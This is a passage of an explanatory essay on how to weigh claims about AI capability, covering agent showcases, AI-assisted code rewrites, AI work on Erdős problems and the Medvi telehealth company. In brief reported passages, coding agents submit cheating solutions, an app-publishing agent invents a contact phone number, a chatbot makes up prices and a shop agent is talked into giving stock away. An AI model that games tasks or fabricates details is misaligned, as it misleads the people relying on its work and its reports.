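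Benchmarks can understate ability because their tasks have small budgets, since nobody can afford to run a $20,000 task hundreds of times. A benchmark also counts a failure when a trivial obstacle stops the agent, such as a CAPTCHA that a person could solve in seconds. Kapoor and colleagues add that an average over many tasks does not measure the most an agent can do.

One well-documented success can show that AI agents are capable of at least that much, but a failed run is much weaker evidence of what they can't do, because a better prompt or a little help might have rescued it. When Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer, both failed on their own and submitted solutions that cheated. One of them succeeded with human guidance, so a forecast based only on the first attempts would have underestimated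 what it could do.

Help also makes success harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues say that people disagreed so sharply about the browser and the compiler because it was unclear what either project was meant to measure. Both were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but much less impressive as software that anyone would want to use.

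### An agent publishes an iPhone app

For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write an app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they already knew agents could program and wanted to know whether one could cope with Apple's forms, security certificates, privacy policy and human reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, the tool the Polymarket trader said he had used.

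The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 on preparation, including setting up accounts and a virtual Mac. They did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They thought that hiding the evaluation from current models was pointless, and that an agent that passes a test of ability has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test.

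In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were needed because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. For example, Apple blocks software from clicking through some security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was avoidable, because the researchers had already given the agent the login details it could not find.

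The agent also made up the contact phone number that Apple asks for, instead of requesting the real one. Apple's reviewers approved the app, and the researchers noticed the fake number only when they later reviewed the logs. They suggest that telling the agent about the evaluation may have encouraged it to make up the number. The finished app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and one of its store screenshots has visible formatting errors.

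The total cost was about $1,000, of which about $25 went on writing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to wake every five minutes and check whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. For someone who wanted to flood the App Store, the relevant cost would be the $25, and the eight hours of preparation would be needed only once. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it.

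The number of attempts is known here, unlike in most viral stories. One official run produced one success, so the 10 to 1 ratio calculated earlier for a single attempt applies, and the run is fairly strong evidence for a 20% success rate over a 2% rate. It is much weaker evidence that the agent is dependable, because a success is only twice as probable at a 90% rate as at 45%, and an agent that succeeds one time in 20 could still have succeeded by luck. The reviewers raised no objections, so the run did not test how the agent would have dealt with them.

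Kapoor and colleagues admit several limits of the method. Other researchers can't repeat such a test exactly, partly because the internet changes and may come to contain solutions. Two runs of one agent may differ more than two different agents do, so these tests can't rank models. Judging the result may take an expert. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the researchers don't think anyone can be sure of finding every error in them.

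### Does a ceiling give early warning?

Kapoor and colleagues recommend these tests mainly as an early warning. They argue that many people may soon be able to do cheaply what an agent can do today at great expense and with help. Since anything common must first be done once, the warning is useful only if such feats usually become common and a forecaster can say roughly when. Google's video of a driverless trip came eight years before Waymo's public service, and Watson's quiz victory never led to a successful cancer adviser.

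In software, the events of 2026 support the claim. Lattner concluded in his February review of the C compiler that agents were taking over the work of rewriting programs in a different language. Three months later, Jarred Sumner used agents to do this with Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, kept producing memory bugs that Rust's compiler would have rejected. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate the code. Such projects are difficult because the original keeps changing during the translation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more.

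Sumner's agents rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Before they started, he spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When he scaled up, the agents began undoing one another's work within two minutes, so he had to forbid certain commands. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it and two others, who had not seen the first one's reasoning, looked for mistakes. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the code.

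Sumner merged the result on 14 May, when it passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests, according to *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026). Other programmers then counted 13,365 blocks of code marked "unsafe", a label that allows operations Rust's compiler cannot check. This is a shortcoming because Sumner wanted Rust for its checks, and tests of Bun's behaviour could not have revealed it. Sumner says he planned a literal translation first, then a gradual clean-up. By July the new version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on millions of devices, as Willison (2026) worked out from the program itself. The new version had not yet reached an ordinary public release of Bun.

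GitHub followed in September. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software behind GitHub's AI assistant into 800,000 lines of Rust, and says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in AI costs, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the work involved 128 separate batches of changes and human review over about 14 and a half weeks, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. In November, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) described a similar move from Python to Rust at Microsoft, on a product already in use.

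So within three to ten months of the winter's showcases, companies were using agents for very large programming jobs on live products. Someone who dismissed the browser in January because it did not compile would have missed this. But the showcases were early evidence of a new way of working more than of what would happen to browsers or compilers. Carlini's compiler could not replace GCC, and Willison did not expect AI-built browsers to compete with Chrome any time soon. After trying the one-agent browser, he forecast that a small team using AI would build a production-quality browser by 2029.

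These rewrites are also success stories from a narrow group. Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft all sell AI coding tools, and Anthropic owns Bun, which is why Sumner could use a version of Claude Fable 5 before its release. He began with a one-week experiment that he did not expect to work. If it had failed, he would have had little reason to write about it. Nobody has counted the rewrites that other companies started and abandoned. The section on programmers' own reports covers whether AI has increased the amount of software that developers in general release.

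### Why a reliable check matters more than a reliable agent

A model that sometimes succeeds at very hard tasks may still be unreliable, even on easy ones. Studies that let a model try a task repeatedly often measure whether any of the tries succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks that people solve easily, instead tests whether a model is consistently right, both on repeated tries and across families of four prompt variants.

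As an agent makes more tries, the chance of at least one success rises, but the chance that every try succeeds falls. If the agent succeeds with probability p and its tries are independent, the chance that all k tries succeed is p^k. A showcase reflects something close to the chance of at least one success, while a customer who relies on the agent every day needs it to succeed every time. An agent that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, and gets through 100 steps without an error only about 5% of the time.

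The Bun rewrite worked because something caught the errors. Without that, the same reasoning would have made its 6,502 commits hopeless. Suppose a perfect check follows each of the 100 steps and the agent may try each step up to three times. The chance that it fails all three tries at a step is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 37,000, so it completes all 100 steps 99.7% of the time. The agent still makes errors at the same rate, but the check turns most of them into retries.

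Access to checks explains much about where agents succeeded, even though real checks are imperfect and an agent's errors tend to repeat. Carlini had GCC and large test suites, Sumner had Bun's tests, and Rust's compiler catches many mistakes before a program can run. No such check covered the phone number in the App Store form, so the invented number wasn't caught.

Anthropic's experiment with a small shop in its office shows the same weakness when customers mean to cause trouble. The first Claude agent to run the shop lost nearly all its revenue to poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. Newer models made a profit each week, until Wall Street Journal journalists talked the agent into giving everything away. To judge whether a showcase will spread, a forecaster should therefore find out what caught the errors during the demonstration and whether ordinary users would have anything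 similar.

### What to report about a showcase

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who runs an open-world evaluation to state exactly what it measures, record every human intervention, do dry runs, report the cost, and analyse and publish the agent's logs. The winter's projects varied widely in how much of this they included.

| Detail | Cursor's browser (Lin's post) | C compiler | iPhone app |
|---|---|---|---|
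| Earlier attempts | Failed ways of coordinating agents | Earlier Claude models on the same task | Two dry runs |
| Human help | Experiments with prompts, in general terms | Test design, at length | All five interventions |
| Faults in the product | None | A list of five | Sound switch, screenshot, invented phone number |
| Cost | "Trillions of tokens", with no price | Just under $20,000 | About $1,000, plus $50 and eight hours of preparation |
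| Means of checking | Public code, at first without build instructions | Public code | Public logs and a published app |

Each detail lets a forecaster make a specific correction. The cost shows who could afford to repeat the result. The account of human help shows how much credit the agent deserves, and the list of faults shows whether the result is a product or a prototype. Working code or published logs reduce f, the chance that the story is false or embellished.

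Companies have least reason to disclose their earlier attempts, which are the nearest thing to a denominator for a success rate. Carlini's results for older models and Lin's account of failed set-ups each give part of that denominator, but neither shows how many other ambitious projects the company tried in the same months and did not write up. Kapoor and colleagues plan a new evaluation every one to two months. If they choose each task before they know how the agent will do, and report failures as fully as they reported the iPhone app, the series will provide an actual success rate for hard, unusual tasks.

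## The claim that AI had solved ten open mathematics problems

The tests that Carlini's and Sumner's agents had to pass caught many mistakes, but a program can pass every test and still be faulty. Mathematics can be checked more strictly, because a result is true if every step of its proof is valid, and anyone with enough training can go through the steps. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5, the company's latest model, had solved ten open mathematics problems. The announcement was wrong, and a mathematician said so almost at once. Over the next 13 months AI models did solve famous open problems, and checking confirmed the solutions.

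### What "open" meant on the Erdős list

The ten problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions, mostly about whole numbers, networks and combinations, and often offered cash for a solution, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Some of his problems are central to their fields, while others interested almost nobody. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

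By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a published solution and failed to find one. So a problem could be listed as open because it was hard, because nobody had seriously tried it, or because someone had solved it in a paper Bloom had never seen.

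### The announcement and the correction

Two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, had been using GPT-5 to look for such papers. Sellke posted that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", though Sellke had said only that they were "listed as open".

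Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had listed them as open only because he did not know of those papers. The Decoder reports that Weil's post disappeared, that the researchers admitted their mistake, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding solutions that a specialist who runs a website on these problems had missed. Some old solutions are hard to find because their authors never mentioned Erdős. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, for example, answered one problem, though the paper's authors seem not to have known it. GPT-5 also found partial results on ten more problems and a misprint in the statement of another. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the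 "solved" column since October, mostly through literature searches of this kind.

Other people repeated Weil's mistake on a smaller scale. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first solution by a language model alone to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Barreto acknowledged the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

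### Seven hundred problems, five new answers

Earlier that month, Google DeepMind had run an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Both announcements lacked the number of problems attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate. A second AI component checked Aletheia's answers and passed 212 as potentially correct. Human mathematicians graded those and took the most promising to specialists, who also searched for earlier solutions.

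| Stage | Answers left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| AI checker thought the answer might be correct | 212 | 30.3% |
| Humans could definitely mark it right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 63 answers, 50 were valid proofs of the wrong thing, because the website or Erdős had worded a problem badly or because Aletheia had read a technical term differently from how it was intended. Often this made the problem trivial. Of the remaining 13, five pointed to a published solution and three were correct arguments that humans then found in older work. Of the five new solutions, two solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as outside experts recognised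 earlier results.

The team estimated that none of the five would merit a research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. Another of the 13 closely resembled a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and some of the 700 were not really open. The 0.7% is closer to one, but it may be too low. The team didn't have time to grade the 488 answers that the AI checker had rejected, some of which may have been right.

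The study also suggests how often unchecked claims of this kind are false. Someone who posted every answer the AI checker passed would have made about 200 gradable announcements, of which 13 would have answered the question and five would have been news. The value of f in the formula for the probability of hearing a story is therefore large for AI solutions to obscure problems that no expert has examined.

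### Tao on unreported failures

Feng and colleagues stressed their failures on the advice of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) wrote that people who make no progress on an open problem with an AI tool have little reason to report it, and that reports of failure are less likely to go viral. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both failures and successes. Based on the database, the true success rate on Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two".

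Tao pointed out that even a low success rate produces many solutions when there are more than 600 open problems. At 1% per problem, 600 attempts would produce about six successes, with a 99.8% chance of at least one. A headline about AI solving an Erdős problem was therefore almost bound to appear in January 2026, and it gave little information about the success rate. Tao added that the successes were concentrated among the easiest problems and did not yet suggest that the median problem was within reach.

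Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. But before the end of the month, Feng and colleagues listed 281 among the problems that turned out to have solutions already in the literature, although Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones.

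Barreto and Price had meanwhile got a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had learned that the model made little progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a much more significant result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n - 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does a little better, with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this must happen for even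 the best arrangements, and most experts agreed.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved them wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the exponent does not approach 1 as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of -1. Adding a number of length 1 to any point gives another point one unit away, so an arrangement has many unit distances if it comes from a number system with many numbers of length 1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with an infinite sequence of larger, similar systems and used known theorems from algebraic number theory to show that some such sequence has enough numbers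 of length 1 to keep the exponent above 1.

Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains that version and their comments. One of the nine was Bloom, who had corrected Weil in October. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the original paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

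The problem's fame made it easier to establish that the result was new. Noga Alon believed that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, so a forgotten solution in an old paper was very unlikely. The October claim had failed because the solutions GPT-5 found, though correct, were not new. A forecaster who reads that AI has solved an open problem should therefore ask how many people had tried to solve it.

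The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about what kind of ability the result showed. Bloom thought humans had missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to know the relevant number theory and spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, while AI had both the knowledge and the patience. Gowers misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians' work would soon be over. He was relieved to learn it was a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer finding by trying many things and getting lucky. But he bet that progress was not about to stall, and that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that would be hard to explain away.

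In April, Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within about a month.

OpenAI found the proof while running the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", and did not say how many problems the collection contained. It measured how often its models solved this problem only after verifying the proof. Neither fact weakens the evidence about what the model can do at its best, because failed attempts don't make a proof less correct. But the announcement included no success rate for famous open problems.

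### Proofs that a computer can check

Few results get the attention of nine specialists, but a proof assistant makes checking much less work. In Lean, the most widely used in this work, the theorem and every step of its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects them. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, each with a proof in Lean. They resolved three more Erdős problems. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the cost of each problem and noted the lack of information about how many others the company had spent $2,000 on without success.

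The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. People claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge worked with Claude and published about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

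The volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the checks. Independent mathematicians compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers were then run in case Lean's kernel had a bug, and they accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

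A 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, which a human had written without AI, also appeared on 20 November. An expert had been reading it for months, and people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

So f is almost zero for a proof that has passed these checks, even if no person has read it. The remaining risk is that the theorem in the code differs from the one in the headline. In May another DeepMind team reported that an agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems, all with Lean proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine covered seven distinct problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Some of the others were variants or one part of a longer question. Torres also reports a finding that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid dynamics did not match its written proof.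 For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities ruled out a difference between the theorem in the code and the one in the headline by comparing the code with Mathlib's statement.

### How often the models succeed

The Riemann proof took Alpöge months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, so it is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. Adamczewski and Bloom measured what models can do alone. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, picking those whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a Lean proof.

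GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These scores may be too low, because a model could find an argument but fail to write it in Lean.

Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the number of problems Astra had solved to five. One of these, probably the oldest on the list, was a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, which Astra showed was false. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

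Repeated attempts show that the chance of success varies by problem and is not 3% for each. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved two others in one of three attempts each, and the 1931 problem in two of four. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. A buyer who pays for another attempt at a problem the model has already failed several times should expect much less than a 3% chance of success. One success on a problem is a good sign that the model could solve it again.

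A forecaster also cannot compare the 3% directly with Tao's figure for January. Tao's one or two percent was a share of the whole list, and the problems solved were mostly obscure. Astra's 3% came from far harder problems, which Bloom had selected for their interest and difficulty.

### Why the October error was a bad reason to dismiss later claims

*OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), a Bloomberg column published days after Weil's post, took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". That inference was mistaken, because the blunder gave almost no information about whether a model could solve an open problem. No model had been shown to try and fail. The blunder was good evidence that an OpenAI executive would announce a mathematical result without checking it, so forecasters were right to raise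 f for similar posts. The search was mildly encouraging, since it showed that GPT-5 could recognise the answer to a research question in papers that did not highlight it.

Suppose that at the start of May 2026 a forecaster gave a 5% chance that AI could solve a famous open problem on its own, and a 90% chance that OpenAI would announce such a success if it happened. Suppose also that, remembering the October claim, the forecaster set f, the chance of an announcement without a real success, at 0.5. A bare post from an executive would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1 and would raise the 5% to about 9%. The unit distance announcement came with a published proof that nine mathematicians had verified. If the chance of all that without a real success was one in 1,000, the ratio was 900 to 1, and the forecaster should have moved to about 98%.

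OpenAI's record has little effect on the second calculation, because the forecaster no longer has to rely on the company's word. Someone who applied the October value of f to every later claim would have stayed near 9% even after the strongest evidence yet. They would then have been badly unprepared six months later, when a computer certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

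## Medvi and the two-person billion-dollar company

Claims that AI made a company succeed can't be checked the way a computer checks a proof. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on a podcast that one person would build a billion-dollar company, which he said would have been unimaginable without AI. On 2 April 2026 the New York Times profiled a firm that seemed to have come close.

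The firm was Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of the profile, describes how Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000, two months of work and more than a dozen AI tools. Medvi opened in September 2024 and got 300 customers in its first month. In 2025 it had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million. Its only employees were Gallagher and his younger brother Elliot, and it was on track for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026.

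The Times saw Medvi's financial records and interviewed Gallagher's business partners, far more checking than the Polymarket screenshot received, so the 2025 sales are unlikely to have been invented. Altman told the paper that he appeared to have won a bet with friends about when such a company would arrive, and that he would like to meet Medvi's founder.

### From projected sales to a company's value

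The $1.8 billion was a projection of one year's sales. The Times had asked whether a "$1.8 billion company" with two employees was possible, a phrase that usually describes what a company is worth, but the same article said that Medvi had no official valuation and had raised no outside money. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* points out that investors, buyers or the stock market normally establish a company's value, and none of them had priced Medvi.

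Readers soon lost the distinction. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company”* that the profile went viral as a victory for AI. Gallagher posted the next day that he had been building the fastest-growing company in history, according to Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*. Even sceptics repeated inflated versions of the number they were criticising. The Decoder's *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising* stated that the company had reportedly already reached $1.8 billion in revenue. By the end of April, Pharma Now's *Medvi's GLP-1 Model Exposes Compounding Enforcement Gaps* (2026) described Medvi as "valued at $1.8 billion".

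The $1.8 billion projection was optimistic. Gallagher said Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. Reaching $1.8 billion would take an average of $4.9 million a day, so sales had to keep growing quickly. Some of that growth was supposed to come from erectile dysfunction drugs, which Medvi had started selling in February.

A buyer might still have paid a billion dollars for Medvi, about 15 times its 2025 profit. That is not an unusual price for a growing company, but it would have been high for one whose main product depended on a legal exception that the government was closing.

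### Who did the work

Medvi is a middleman. Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other tools to write software and website copy, make advertisements and answer customers. Two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Their platforms let almost any business sell prescription drugs under its own name.

As Medvi grew, it relied more on other people. Its chatbot sometimes made up prices, which Gallagher honoured. It also forwarded customers who wanted to talk to a person to his mobile phone, which led to more than 1,000 calls. He then connected Medvi to his two partners' programs, which handled the calls. He also replaced an online legal service with a law firm and AI accounting tools with an accounting firm. He hired agencies to buy advertising and took on two engineers on contract.

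Sales per employee is misleading for a company like Medvi because it leaves out its suppliers' employees. Medvi had about $200 million in sales per employee. Hims & Hers Health, an older online seller of similar drugs, had $2.4 billion in sales and 2,442 employees, or a little under $1 million per employee. At that ratio, Medvi would have needed about 400 employees. AI may explain some of the gap, but much of it reflects work done by people on other companies' payrolls. Medvi's costs in 2025 were about $336 million, and the profile lists platform fees first, then marketing, then software.

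Gallagher's previous company, Watch Gang, sold wristwatches by subscription, employed 60 people and never made a profit. AI is one difference between Watch Gang and Medvi. Another is that in 2024 huge numbers of Americans wanted cheap weight-loss drugs without visiting a doctor.

### A market that lifted many sellers

Medvi sold compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves instead of buying from the manufacturer. US law generally bars pharmacies from copying an approved drug but makes an exception during shortages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared Wegovy in shortage in March 2022 and tirzepatide, the drug in Zepbound, that December. *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports* (Buntz, 2026) describes how companies rushed to sell compounded versions. Revenue at Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, rose from $119 million in 2022 to $377 million in 2024, and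 weight-loss drugs made up about two thirds of its sales in the first ten months of 2024.

Medvi was also one of many similar sellers. A lawsuit against OpenLoop alleges that Medvi was one of at least a dozen nearly identical online shops using the same doctors, pharmacies and software. The FDA sent more than 55 warning letters to online sellers on a single day in September 2025, then 30 more in February 2026 and 25 in June. Some sellers may have received more than one letter, but there were clearly dozens of sellers, and all could buy the same AI tools.

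Medvi was singled out from a group that includes those other shops. In a booming market with dozens of similar sellers, one will be the largest, and a journalist looking for an example of Altman's prediction will find it. Medvi's size is still surprising. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, estimated in January 2026 that up to 1.5 million Americans were using compounded drugs of this type. Medvi's 250,000 customers at the end of 2025 would be a sixth of that number, if all were still buying. But nobody has shown that Medvi used AI better than its competitors, and its advertising may have been much of what set it apart.

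### What the profile left out

The Times profile did say that Medvi's first website showed models who looked AI-generated, and weight-loss photographs from around the web with the faces changed. It also said Gallagher had since replaced these with pictures of real customers. Techdirt cites the news site Futurism's finding that in March 2026 Medvi's site again showed "Melissa C", "Sandra K" and "Michael P" with the same weight loss as before but entirely different bodies and faces. Futurism also found that one woman's fingers merged with her phone.

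Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that a search of Facebook's advertising library on 3 April found more than 5,000 active Medvi ads, many from doctors who apparently did not exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". After Business Insider asked Gallagher about the ads, the number active fell to roughly 2,800. He said that outside marketers, paid to send customers to Medvi, ran "maybe 30%" of its advertising, and that Medvi worked to take down ads with undisclosed fake doctors.

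On 20 February, six weeks before the profile, the FDA sent a warning letter addressed to Medvi. The agency objected that the company's name on pictures of the drugs suggested that Medvi made them, and that phrases such as "same active ingredient as Wegovy" falsely implied FDA approval. Medvi replied on 8 April that the website in the letter, medvi.io, belonged to a marketing agency and that Medvi had never received a letter. However, an archived version of that site from January sent customers to Medvi's sign-up pages, and its terms named Medvi's legal entity as the contracting company.

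A class action filed on 20 March accuses Medvi of benefiting from marketers' spam emails. It seeks $1,000 per email for a class of at least 100,000 people, so even one email each would come to $100 million, more than Medvi's 2025 profit. A separate case names OpenLoop and a pharmacy, Triad Rx, as defendants, but not Medvi. It concerns tirzepatide tablets that the plaintiff bought through Medvi, and alleges that there is no evidence the drug can work in that form. No court has found any of these allegations to be true.

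The Times later added the warning letter and the spam lawsuit to its article. In an editor's note, it said it should have included them from the start, according to Harrison Dupré in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*.

The critics did not show that the sales were false. Some people on LinkedIn doubted them, and one argued that Medvi's web traffic looked too low for so many customers. These doubts are weaker evidence than records a reporter has examined, though a newspaper's review is not an audit. Techdirt accepts that Medvi made money and argues that it did so through deception. If so, the story is evidence that AI makes persuasive advertising, including fraudulent advertising, very cheap, but much weaker evidence that one person with AI can do the work of a large honest company. The Decoder similarly asked whether a business with transparent marketing could become as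 efficient.

### Medvi since April

Medvi was still operating in late August 2026 and still named OpenLoop among its medical providers. The case against OpenLoop was pending. In April, Medvi's home page had claimed more than 500,000 patients, twice the figure for the end of 2025, but this was the company's own count.

The legal exception has narrowed. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the shortage of semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, over in February 2025. Many sellers then added vitamin B12 and argued that the mixture was no longer a copy. On 1 April 2026, the day before the profile appeared, the FDA said that such a mixture might still count as a copy. A bill before Congress would limit pharmacies to 20 copies of a drug a month, but in August it was still in committee. *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the argument over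 whether compounding gives patients cheaper access or puts them at risk continued at an industry conference in November.

Medvi is a private company and does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders may never learn whether it reached $1.8 billion in 2026. A forecaster should not count the projection as an achieved result just because nobody has announced that the company missed it.

### How often new companies succeed

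An estimate of how likely another Medvi is should start from the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a relevant group. Among new business establishments with employees, US Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that about four in five are still open after one year, about half after five years and roughly a third after ten. Around five in eight of those that survive the first year therefore reach their fifth. Medvi passed its second anniversary in September 2026, so judging by the general record, it has better than even odds of lasting to 2029, before any allowance for its legal problems.

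Most surviving businesses are small shops and local services that were never meant to become large, so survival rates are a poor guide to Altman's prediction. Start-ups with venture capital are a closer comparison, because investors choose them for their chance of growing very big. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) studied what founders of such companies received when the company was sold, went public or closed. Almost three quarters received nothing, but a few received more than a billion dollars, which pulled the average up to $5.8 million. Such figures are reliable only if the data include failures as well as successes. John Cochrane's correction of venture capital returns, discussed later, was designed to solve the problem of missing failures.

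Very few start-ups reach a billion dollars. In an article that popularised the term "unicorn", the venture capitalist Aileen Lee counted 39 American software companies founded since 2003 that had done so by 2013. They were roughly one in 1,500 of the software start-ups that had received venture capital. An even smaller share of companies without venture capital, such as Medvi, reach that size.

The rate at which new unicorns appear can also change a great deal without any change in technology. The research firm CB Insights counted more than 500 new unicorns worldwide in 2021, when interest rates were low, and about 70 in 2023, after rates had risen.

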